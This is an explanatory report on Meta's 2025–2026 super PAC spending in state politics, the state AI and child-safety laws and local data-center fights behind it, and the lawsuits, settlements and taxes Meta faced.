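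Other technology donors defended their spending as an effort to catch up with organized labor. *'Woke up the sleeping giant'* quotes Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive who put $5 million into a separate committee, as saying, "In California, the unions control Sacramento." Unions do spend heavily, but the largest union-related contribution in ProPublica's list of recent large transactions by political groups in California is $5.4 million, compared with Meta's $45 million. The list understates union spending because unions report much of it to the state instead of the IRS, and Meta meant its $45 million for many states. Even so, a single payment about eight times the largest union-related contribution on the list goes beyond catching up.

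### One controlling shareholder

Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta but only about 13% of the economic interest, according to a shareholder proposal in *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, an entry in a database maintained by PRI, a network of investors. Meta's Class A shares, which the public buys, carry one vote each, while its Class B shares carry ten.

Rick Hasen, a professor of election law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Nguyen that the super PAC was a way for Zuckerberg "to spend the company's money on his political choices." Elon Musk spent more than $235 million of his own money on the 2024 election. Because Meta paid the $65 million, Zuckerberg's share of the cost was roughly $8.5 million, and the other shareholders bore the rest.

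Meta responds that its executives' personal politics do not influence its contributions. That is plausible here, because having groups for both parties and focusing on AI looks like a company protecting its business, and it would be odd to expect Zuckerberg to pay for that himself. The objection would be much stronger if Meta spent the money on races unrelated to technology. Hasen's narrower point, that a super PAC Zuckerberg did not want would not exist, holds either way.

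The sum is also tiny for Meta, which took in about that much every three hours in 2025, when its revenue was $201 billion. Shareholders have little reason to worry about the cost, though they might worry about the company's reputation or making enemies in state governments.

Shareholders did not vote on Meta's political spending in 2026. They brought ten proposals to the annual meeting on May 27, on subjects from AI data to climate commitments, but none addressed it. This may be partly because the deadline for submitting proposals under federal rules probably fell in December 2025, when shareholders could know that Meta had super PACs but not that it had given them $65 million.

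Two of the ten proposals concerned Zuckerberg's control. One was to give each share one vote, and the other was to publish voting results separately for each class of stock. The board opposed both, arguing that the two-class structure lets the company focus on the long term and that independent directors already look after shareholders' interests.

The proposal for equal votes lost with 26% support, not counting abstentions, according to the totals in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Meta does not say how each class voted. But if every Class B share at the meeting opposed the proposal, about 85% of Class A votes supported it. That is close to the 88% of outside shareholders who backed the same idea in 2025, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. If every Class B share also opposed the proposal to publish results by class, about 65% of Class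 A votes supported it.

Zuckerberg could also have voted down, by himself, a proposal on political spending, whatever the other shareholders thought of the super PACs.

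## What did Meta fear from state governments?

Meta said it feared that states would pass conflicting AI laws and slow American companies down while China caught up. But the main state AI laws in place by late 2026 required fairly little of a company Meta's size. States and towns have much more power over Meta through its data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Data centers need land, electricity, water and permits, and many voters turned against these projects in 2026.

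### Meta's stated case

In September 2025 Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland told Axios that the company's national group was meant to fend off poorly written state technology proposals. She said states had introduced 1,100 that year and that such proposals could hurt the United States in its AI race with China. Brian Rice, the Meta vice president, said a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" threatened innovation and investment.

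The 1,100 refers to bills introduced, and most state bills never become law. Meta was probably counting only AI bills rather than all technology bills, since the number is close to other tallies of AI bills for 2025. By September, 38 states had adopted around 100 AI measures that year, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures reported by Quartz. Many of these hardly affect AI developers, such as laws that govern state agencies' use of AI or punish people who make deepfakes.

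Still, a company has to deal with bills before they pass. Axios noted that technology lobbyists had been very effective in Washington, where Congress passes little, but that bills often pass much more easily in statehouses. Meta had spent most of its political money on federal lobbying, so it had reason to worry about the fifty state legislatures.

### Which state laws apply to Meta?

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers companies that train AI models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Meta earns far more than that, and its newest models very probably exceed the computing threshold. Such a company must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. It must also publish a report when it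 releases a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, and it can't punish employees who raise concerns. The law doesn't set a minimum safety level for models or let the state block a release.

New York's RAISE Act has much the same requirements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

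California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which people use for company or friendship, and it probably covers some of the AI characters on Meta's apps. Operators must say that the chatbot is a machine if users might think otherwise, and must have a published procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images for that user.

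Texas considered a demanding bill on companies whose AI makes important decisions about people, then passed a much milder one in 2025. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act mainly bans AI built with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, discriminate illegally or produce child sexual abuse material. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a problem before suing. The act also stops cities and counties from regulating AI systems, so Texas had already prevented differing local rules before Meta began spending there.

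Illinois has regulated particular uses of AI. One law bars companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, which could affect Meta if a chatbot on its apps posed as a therapist. Another bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants. It applies to Meta only as an employer.

| Law | In force from | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
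| California SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Texas AI law | January 1, 2026 | Up to $200,000 per violation, plus daily fines if it continues |
| Illinois AI therapy law | August 2025 | Up to $10,000 per violation |

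When Newsom signed SB 53, Meta called it a positive step toward balanced regulation, though five days earlier it had given its national group $45 million to help fend off state laws. Meta was less friendly to the RAISE Act, at least indirectly. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group that Meta and IBM founded, called the bill unworkable and paid for ads against it. Meta seems to have left most of the public arguing over SB 243 and the Texas and Illinois laws to trade associations.

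Meta had more reason to fear laws that might have passed. In 2024 California's legislature approved SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down and to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Meta opposed the bill, partly because it was publishing its models for anyone to download. A developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, and might have worried about being held responsible for what those people did. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but his term ends in January 2027. If Meta expected his successor to be more willing to sign such a bill, that would help explain why it put $20 million into California in 2025, which the laws then in force do not fully explain.

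### Why states became the battleground

The simplest way for Meta to avoid fifty sets of rules would be federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025, the House passed a Republican budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Lobbyists for Meta and other large technology companies reportedly pressed the Senate to keep the ban. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

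Meta announced its California super PAC eight weeks after the vote. The company has not said that the vote prompted its decision, but the timing is consistent with that. Congress had declined to block state laws, so a company that disliked them had to deal with state lawmakers.

Republicans tried again that November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). They hoped to attach the language to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but the final bill left it out. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding.

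An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has fought every federal preemption effort since that month, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about the basic rule. Congress can override state laws, and sometimes an agency can if Congress has authorized it, but a president cannot do so alone. The order could still discourage states that did not want to lose money or go to court.

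The most serious bipartisan attempt came on June 4, 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override certain state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Unlike the ten-year ban, it offered federal rules in exchange. The 269-page draft would have required audits of leading AI developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, labor unions and consumer advocates objected, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. At the end of November, EPIC was still arguing that state laws should stand.

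Even a successful bill of this kind would have solved only part of Meta's problem. The draft covered state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That category fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but not a town's decision about where to allow a data center. In his order, Trump also said that the national law he wanted should leave in place states' child-safety rules and most of their data center rules.

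Other parts of the industry still wanted Congress to act. Leading the Future, the super PAC network that Meta did not join, seeks light regulation and one national rulebook, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The network spent heavily on congressional races, while Meta spent at the state level. The two strategies are compatible, since Meta would benefit from having fewer strict state laws only as long as Congress did not override them.

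### How much would a patchwork cost Meta?

Meta probably hasn't had much to fear from state governments so far. The two laws on large AI developers are similar enough that one safety plan, with small changes, should satisfy both. The top fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and Meta took in that much revenue in less than three minutes in 2025. Writing reports and tracking incidents also costs money, but Meta already publishes documents about its models and employs people to assess their risks.

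Laws that let users sue, however, could be expensive for Meta. At $1,000 per violation, 100,000 successful claims under SB 243 would cost $100 million. Under older state laws on biometric data, Meta agreed to pay $650 million in Illinois and $1.4 billion in Texas over its use of facial recognition on people's photos. But those sums came from strict laws rather than conflicting ones, and Meta would have paid more if every state had copied Illinois's law.

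The main weakness of the patchwork argument is that the ten-year ban would have removed state rules without putting national ones in their place. A company that objected only to differences between states would be content with any single standard. It could have asked Congress to adopt SB 53 for the whole country, or supported candidates who promised to copy it.

Differing state rules do more harm to small companies, which may not have a lawyer for each state. California and New York dealt with this by putting their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Large companies also routinely handle differences between states. Every state has its own law on telling customers about stolen data, for example, and Meta has complied with these laws for years.

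Meta's better argument is that state laws could let California legislators make choices for people in Texas, who cannot vote them out. Running a different chatbot in each state is inconvenient, so a company may apply the strictest state's rule to everyone. Supporters of state laws can answer that this is the company's choice, since Meta knows roughly where its users are and already varies its products between countries. They also say that Congress has had years to write a national law. In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, arguing that it would leave people unprotected until Congress acted.

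The China argument is stronger against some rules than others. Requiring companies to publish a safety plan seems unlikely to make the United States lose its lead. Chinese companies must follow rules too, including registering many public AI services with the government and labeling AI-generated content. A ban on building data centers would be much more serious, because it would limit how much computing power American companies have.

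### Meta's data centers

In November 2025 Meta said it would spend $600 billion in the United States by the end of 2028, mostly on AI infrastructure and the workforce to support it. That is about 9,200 times its super PAC budget. In January 2026 it expected at least $115 billion in capital spending that year. If friendlier state governments could save Meta even a small part of this, or keep a few large projects on schedule, the benefit would easily exceed its political spending.

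Meta's public statements about its super PACs talked about AI laws and hardly about buildings. Rice did mention threats to "investments in AI," and data centers are where most of that investment goes. The company also had large projects in the first two states where it spent:

- In Texas, Meta has data centers in Fort Worth, Temple and El Paso. It announced the El Paso one in October 2025 as a $1.5 billion project that could grow to one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.
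- In Illinois, it has a data center in DeKalb and a 20-year deal for the output of the Clinton nuclear plant, about 1.1 gigawatts, starting in June 2027. The plant will keep supplying the local grid, and Meta's payments will replace a state subsidy that ends that year.

The Clinton deal shows how much Meta's plans depend on state policy. The plant's owner had planned to close it in 2017, but Illinois kept it open with a subsidy funded by electricity customers. States can also make projects more expensive. In February 2026, a month before the Illinois primary, Governor JB Pritzker proposed a two-year pause on new tax breaks for data centers.

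Meta has many other places to build, including a very large campus in New Albany, Ohio. This partly protects it because it can threaten to go elsewhere, but the threat weakens if many states turn against data centers at once.

### Who decides where a data center goes?

Texas cities can use zoning to decide what people may build, but counties generally cannot, so land outside city limits is much easier to develop. According to The Texas Tribune's *The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county* (2026), only 12% of the state's existing data centers are outside city limits, but nearly half of the planned ones are. Texas had 335 data centers and at least 248 more planned.

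| Decision | Who makes it in Texas | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Land use inside a city | The city | San Marcos barred data centers |
| Land use outside a city | Usually nobody | Hill County paused construction, then gave up after a lawsuit |
| Connection to the main grid | The state and the grid operator, ERCOT | Governor Greg Abbott paused new approvals |
| Permits for air pollution | The state environmental commission | Abbott halted data center permits in September; the commission resumed them in November |
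| Water supply | Mostly local utilities and water districts | A utility board refused one Hood County project |
| Sales tax | The legislature | Democrats campaigned against the industry's exemption |
| Property tax breaks | Counties, cities and other local bodies | Developers sought them in Hood County |

State officials in Texas hold the most valuable powers over data centers. A county can cause a developer trouble for months, but a data center can't run without electricity. By May 2026, large projects had asked ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, for 439 gigawatts, five times the grid's record demand. Data centers made up about 89% of that. Developers will not build all of them, and many probably apply in several places at once, but the state has to decide who gets connected.

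The tax exemption is large too. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Good Jobs First, a group critical of business subsidies, projected a cost of nearly $3.3 billion. The industry's trade association says data centers generated $3.2 billion in state and local taxes in 2023. These figures help both sides sound convincing about the money, but they cover different periods, so one does not offset the other.

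In Illinois, by contrast, counties can zone land outside cities, so a developer cannot avoid local control just by building in the countryside.

### Hood County

In Hood County, a rural area of 62,000 people southwest of Fort Worth, residents oppose data centers that the county has little power to stop. Developers have proposed eight there, on more than 7,600 acres. They have mostly kept the future operators secret, and no public information links the projects to Meta, whose Texas sites are in cities.

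Residents could not find out how much water the largest project, Comanche Circle, would use. They warned of up to 1 million gallons a day, according to The Texas Tribune. The developer asked the local water district for 150,000. He later said this was a mistake and that his three projects together would use less than 50,000 gallons of groundwater. Of the seven plans the county received, only one included an estimate of how much power the project would need.

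On February 10, 2026, Hood County's commissioners considered a six-month moratorium on new industrial development while they studied the effects. Eight hours into the meeting, the county attorney told them about a letter to the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, from Paul Bettencourt, a Republican state senator from Houston who chairs the committee on local government. Bettencourt asked Paxton to investigate counties that adopted a moratorium and "explore any necessary legal actions," according to the Star-Telegram. Jared Patterson, a Republican member of the Texas House, co-wrote the letter, Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Citizen Pleas for Moratorium on Data Centers* reported. The accounts of the letter don't connect it to Meta.

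The two lawmakers argued that a county has only the powers that the state constitution or a statute expressly gives it. They also cited their 2025 law that makes it harder for cities to impose moratoriums, presumably because a county would not have more freedom than a city to impose one. Dave Eagle, the commissioner who proposed the pause, relied on a 1999 law that gives Hood County special powers to protect the land draining into Lake Granbury and the Brazos River. The county's attorney sided with the lawmakers.

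The moratorium lost 3–2. Two of the three opponents, Kevin Andrews and County Judge Ron Massingill, had already argued that the county lacked the authority, so the letter may have changed only Jack Wilson's vote, if it changed any, but that one vote was enough to decide the result. A second attempt two weeks later failed with the same people on each side (KERA News, 2026). The commissioners asked Paxton for an opinion instead. In August they were still waiting, and his US Senate campaign had received thousands of dollars from the data center industry (Love, 2026, *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign*).

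Supporters of the moratorium objected most to Bettencourt being the one who intervened. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that campaigned for the moratorium, noted that his district was almost 300 miles away. Bettencourt said the state could not let counties block growth with "a crazy patchwork quilt" of regulations. Meta made almost the same complaint about states. A state legislator who makes this argument against counties will have trouble objecting when Congress uses it to override state laws.

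The fight continued after the letter. In March the commissioners unanimously tightened the county's development rules, cutting the share of a site that buildings and parking lots could cover from 50% to 10%. Matt Long, who helped write the rules, admitted that the aim was to keep more data centers from coming. The commissioners then withdrew their approval of a project called Fort Spunky after a water utility turned it down, and its developer sued. Another lawsuit claimed that two delayed projects would create 60,000 jobs, nearly one for every county resident. For comparison, a different Hood County project was expected to create 220 permanent jobs.

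In July a judge dismissed a lawsuit that sought automatic approval for two proposed data centers, so Hood County could keep reviewing them (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*). The county had therefore found a way to slow developers without a moratorium, at least for a while.

Nearby Hill County went further and adopted a one-year pause on May 12. Robert Paterson, a land-use scholar at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that there was no good test case on whether counties may do this. He thought Hill County had a decent argument because its pause was temporary and concerned public health and safety. A developer sued the county and its commissioners for $100 million. On June 4, according to Goldenstein (2026) in *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*, the county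 replaced the pause with a checklist for developers, and Texas still had no test case.

### The backlash in 2026

Cities had a stronger legal position. In June, San Marcos used its zoning rules to become the first Texas city to ban data centers, and Bettencourt again promised a legal challenge (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*).

By then, leading Republicans were changing sides. On June 30 Abbott called for a ban on data centers in rural neighborhoods (Ardary, 2026, *Abbott wants to prohibit building of data centers in rural Texas neighborhoods*). He later paused new grid approvals until the state finished an audit. The pause probably did not affect Meta's El Paso project, because El Paso is not on ERCOT's grid. On September 21 he told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits as well.

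Abbott still lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who blamed him for the speed of construction (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Hinojosa wants a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Two weeks after the election, Texas regulators resumed issuing permits (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). Developers may have had a short time to get approvals before Hinojosa took office.

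On the same day, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects in general. Ohio held 21 of the measures. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Stanciuc and Betz (2026) counted measures in ten states, while Ruddock counted them in thirteen.

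One of the defeats involved Meta's own plan for a $1 billion data center of up to 1.4 gigawatts in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000. (The final cost would have to be far higher, since a gigawatt of AI computing costs tens of billions of dollars.) *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (Ali, 2026) reports that voters prohibited data center development and removed three city commissioners. Stanciuc described the three as the mayor and two commissioners who had backed Meta's project. The prohibition may not stop a project that was already under way, but officials elsewhere will have noticed that voters removed the ones who supported it.

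The 40 of 41 figure overstates how united the country is, because measures like these tend to reach the ballot in places where residents are already angry. An NBC News exit poll is a better guide. In it, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, and 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though people often say this about any issue a pollster names. Ruddock also warned that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race, and voters had plenty of other complaints, including the price of groceries and gas.

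Georgia and Maine elected governors who want to pause data center construction. In Georgia, Democrats also won control of the Public Service Commission, which regulates electric utilities, for the first time since 1996. Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned US capacity.

### Could friendly legislators remove local opposition?

State legislators could take away some of local governments' power to block large projects by forbidding moratoriums, limiting zoning, or giving the state sole authority to approve them. Texas had already restricted moratoriums by cities, and in Hood County two lawmakers put pressure on the county with only a letter. Legislators also control the sales tax exemption. For these reasons, it seems sensible that Meta spent on statehouses rather than on hundreds of city councils, although its party groups' filings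 would have let them support local candidates too.

But legislators answer to the same voters. Hunt and McAfee (2026) report in *Austin-area residents are pushing for data center bans* that Texans of both parties were calling in August for limits on data centers' use of water and power, while divided state leaders had done little. Some state officials wanted to give counties more authority. Republicans whom Meta helped in the March primaries would have had to defend any pro-industry vote to these voters, and Abbott's change of position suggests that many would not have tried. Overriding towns could also hurt the industry by turning a dispute about one site into an issue in the next statewide election.

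Some local powers are also hard for a state government to override. For example, a water utility can turn down a data center by saying it doesn't have enough water. A legislature could order the utility to serve the data center, but the order wouldn't add water to the aquifer.

The industry's other option was to persuade residents directly. Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to Leading the Future, had about $50 million for a campaign on data centers, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. The group argued that companies should pay for the power and infrastructure they use, and named Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models for other states. Georgia and Texas have since elected governors who want to pause data center construction.

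Making companies cover their own costs at least responds to residents' complaints. People in Hood County wanted to know where the water would come from, how loud the site would be and what would happen to their electricity bills. Meta could answer such questions without a super PAC in the towns where it builds.

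## Did Meta's court cases and child-safety laws play a part?

Child-safety laws were one of Meta's stated reasons for its election spending, but there is little evidence that it was trying to get out of its court cases. The candidates it backed had almost no power over the lawsuits, although the timing and the sums involved give some reason to suspect a link. When Meta's groups began buying ads in February 2026, it was on trial in two states over harm to children. It has since agreed to pay nearly every state a share of up to about $18 billion, and in October a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in a separate case over privacy and hate speech. Spending $65 million to get friendlier state governments would be a small expense compared with those amounts.

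### The cases in February 2026

Mark Zuckerberg testified to a jury in Los Angeles on February 18, the day the New York Times reported Meta's election plans. Five other major cases were in the courts at the time.

| Case | Who sued | Main claim | Stage in February 2026 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles addiction case | A young woman, KGM | Meta and YouTube designed addictive features | On trial from January 27 | $6 million verdict in March |
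| New Mexico child-safety case | The state | Meta harmed children's mental health and safety | On trial from February 2 | $375 million penalty in March, then a $567 million order in August |
| School district cases | About 1,200 districts | Social media raised schools' mental health costs | Awaiting trial | The first district settled in May |
| States' youth cases | Most state attorneys general | Meta addicted children and misled the public about it | Awaiting trial | Settlement in August |
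| New Mexico privacy case | The state | Meta misled users about privacy and hate speech | Awaiting trial | $25 billion penalty in October |
| Federal antitrust case | Federal Trade Commission | Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp to keep a monopoly | Meta had won, and the agency was appealing | Meta's win stood as of spring |

KGM said that she became addicted to social media as a child and that it worsened her mental health problems, according to Fortune (2026). *Mark Zuckerberg takes the stand in landmark trial over social media addiction* (Najib, Schulze and colleagues, 2026) describes the claim that Meta and YouTube knowingly built features that encouraged compulsive use. Her lawyers had to show that the companies did this knowingly. Zuckerberg testified that Meta did not aim to get people to spend more time on Instagram, according to Semafor's *Meta CEO testifies in landmark social media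 addiction trial* (2026). The jury found both companies liable and assigned Meta 70% of the $6 million in damages, or $4.2 million.

That is a trivial sum for Meta, but the case was a bellwether, a test that helps both sides judge what similar claims are worth. Meta disclosed in *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), the legal note in its first-quarter report to investors, that more than 100,000 people had also demanded arbitration over similar harms. If each of them won $4.2 million, Meta would owe over $420 billion. The actual total will be far lower, since many claims will fail and most of the rest will settle for much less, but the potential liability explains why investors cared about such a small verdict.

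The New Mexico jury reached its verdict one day before the Los Angeles jury. After a second phase without a jury, the judge ruled on August 6 that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a whole community. He ordered Meta to pay about $567 million toward repairing the harm and to change how its apps work in the state, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026). New Mexico had asked for about $3.7 billion. Meta has asked the court to throw out both judgments, and the court has paused enforcement.

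Meta settled the first school district case, brought by a Kentucky district, about three weeks before the trial, after YouTube, Snap and TikTok had settled, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026).

In the antitrust case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wanted to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which could have changed the company more than any fine. A federal judge ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025, largely because Meta now competes with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January. State legislators have no say in the case, so it can't explain Meta's spending on races for state office.

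### The settlement with the states

Attorneys general from nearly every state began investigating social media companies together in 2021, according to the Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General Jay Jones Announces a $17 Billion Landmark Settlement with Meta*. Many of them sued Meta in 2023. They alleged that Meta had designed features that drove compulsive use by children and teenagers, illegally collected data on children under 13, and lied about the risks, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The federal case, which involved 29 states, went to trial in Oakland on August 18, 2026. Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing, according to News From The States.

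Accounts of the settlement's size differ. The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) reports at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus $5 billion if other companies adopt comparable protections. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) counts 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories as participants. Meta (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion and lists one more participant, Texas, which is not on California's list. Texas's share presumably accounts for most of the difference. Rijo found a maximum of $18.59 billion in Meta's third-quarter report, which is higher because it includes about $500 million for separate privacy claims. Florida, New Mexico and the US Virgin Islands are continuing their own cases.

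By Meta's count, the guaranteed part is about $12.7 billion, or $1.27 billion a year. Meta takes in that much revenue in a little over two days. The changes to its apps may cost it more, because advertisers pay for users' attention and the agreement limits how much of it Meta can get from teenagers:

- Users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift.
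- Meta will block them from most of both apps between midnight and 6 a.m., though they can still send messages.
- They won't see how many likes a post has, and they can choose a feed that an algorithm has not personalized.
- An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years.

Meta owes the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour limit, a nighttime block and age checks, and pay matching amounts. Meta's limits would then tighten to one hour per app and a block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta argues that teenagers who run out of time on one app open another. That is surely true of many of them, but a company worried about losing teenagers to its competitors would make the same argument.

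The agreement still needed court approval when the parties announced it. It also leaves Meta facing thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

### The $25 billion penalty in New Mexico

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, took two separate cases against Meta to trial, one over privacy and one over child safety. The state filed the older case, on privacy, in 2021, before Torrez took office. It concerned the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. The state later added claims about how Facebook moderated content, including that some prominent accounts got lighter scrutiny under its hate speech rules.

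On September 25, 2026, a jury found that Meta had willfully broken New Mexico's consumer protection law 43,899,720 times, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). The maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation would have totaled $219 billion, more than Meta's 2025 revenue. Judge Francis Mathew reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.4 billion, according to *Meta to pay $25B in New Mexico case over misleading Facebook users* (Stan, 2026).

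This award to New Mexico, a state of about two million people, is roughly twice what Meta guaranteed to 48 states combined. It also exceeds the $14.8 billion in general revenue that the state expects for fiscal 2028. Interest at 15% adds $3.75 billion for each year Meta does not pay.

Meta has said it will appeal. According to MediaPost's *Meta Blasts New Mexico Request For $40 Billion Fine* (2026), it argued that the jury never found that anyone in New Mexico had seen the misleading statements or been harmed by them, and that so large a penalty would "cause legitimate businesses to flee New Mexico in droves." The first argument is more serious than the second, which is exaggerated because few businesses have enough customers to commit 43 million violations. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that legal experts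 said Meta had a strong basis for seeking a reduction, so it may end up paying much less.

The penalty cannot have been a reason for the election spending, because Meta funded its groups more than a year before the penalty. But Meta knew the case was coming, and by spring 2026 the state had indicated that it might seek as much as $62.85 billion.

### What Meta meant by putting parents in charge

One of the three aims Meta gave its national group was to put parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. Its California group has a similar aim, according to Fox Business. Most of the relevant laws concern who should check a child's age and who should be held responsible when nobody does, and have little to do with AI.

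Meta supports bills that would require app stores, in practice mostly Apple's and Google's, to verify each user's age and get a parent's approval before a child could download an app. Utah passed the first such law in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana passed similar ones within months. A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, shortly before it would have taken effect, comparing it to a rule that bookstores check the age of every customer. The state appealed. California chose a milder version, which Meta and Google both supported. From 2027, a parent who sets up a child's device will enter the child's age, and the device will pass an age range on to apps.

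Other state laws put duties on the platforms themselves. New York passed a law in 2024 that bars social media companies from showing minors an algorithmic feed without a parent's consent. Virginia passed a law requiring platforms to limit users under 16 to an hour a day unless a parent agrees to more. NetChoice, a trade association that Meta belongs to, has challenged many such laws in court.

Meta defends the app-store approach on its page about political engagement by complaining of a "patchwork of different laws that are cumbersome for parents." The company says almost the same about AI laws, but the argument is better for app stores. A teenager may use dozens of apps, and a parent can more easily approve them in one place than prove a child's age to each company. Fewer companies would also hold copies of people's identity documents.

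Meta has other reasons to like these bills. Apple and Google would pay for the age checks and take much of the blame when the checks failed. The rules would apply equally to TikTok and Snapchat, so Meta would not lose children to a competitor with weaker checks. Meta could also tell parents like KGM's that a parent had to approve the download.

Even so, the bills would leave Meta with some responsibility. A company that receives a user's age can no longer say it didn't know the user was 12, and federal privacy law is much stricter for companies that know this. The bills would also help many families whose children now lie about their age.

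The main weakness of app-store laws is that they regulate only whether a child gets the app. The lawsuits were about what the app does afterward, such as sending notifications at night or offering filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. A parent who approves Instagram for a 14-year-old has not agreed to each of those features and may not know about them. An app-store law alone would not address most of the conduct in these lawsuits.

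The August settlement weakens the idea that Meta could avoid its own duties by supporting duties for app stores. Meta accepted a nighttime block and a daily limit, though it kept to the principle that parents may lift them. It also promised to strengthen its own age detection. The settlement gave Meta another reason to want app-store laws. In the same announcement, Meta said it would keep pressing for them because it needed verified ages to apply the limits to as many teenagers as possible.

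The lawsuits also made it harder for Meta to find allies on child safety. The National PTA, which represents parents and teachers, had supported Meta's initiatives involving children. In February 2026 it told its members that it would stop seeking money from Meta, citing "heightened public scrutiny and legal cases," according to the Tech Transparency Project's *National PTA Cuts Ties with Meta* (2026).

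### Illinois taxes social media

On February 18, the day Zuckerberg testified, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois proposed a monthly fee on social media companies based on how many people in the state use them. He expected it to raise about $200 million a year for education, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pritzker Pitches Social-Media Fee in Illinois Budget Plan* (2026). Companies would not be allowed to pass the cost on to users.

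Meta's Illinois group had registered a week before the announcement, so it was not a response. But Meta had reason to expect something similar, because Chicago had already enacted a tax on social media platforms in 2025.

Pritzker signed the fee into law in June, along with taxes on digital advertising, prediction markets and cryptocurrency investors. The bill should raise more than $800 million in new revenue, much of it from these four measures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Governor Approves Taxes on Digital Ads, Social Media*. NetChoice had asked him to strike the advertising tax.

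Each month from January 2027, a platform with more than a million users in Illinois will owe $165,000 plus 50 cents for each user above the first million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois to Tax Online Ads, Social Media, Prediction Markets*. A platform with eight million users there would pay about $44 million a year. The state's advertising tax could cost Meta more, because it takes 10% of what a company earns from targeted advertising in Illinois, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts FY 2027 Budget with Significant State and Local Tax Changes*. Meta gets nearly all its revenue from targeted advertising. It would owe $100 million on every $1 billion of targeted advertising sales in Illinois, which is more than it gave all its super PACs.

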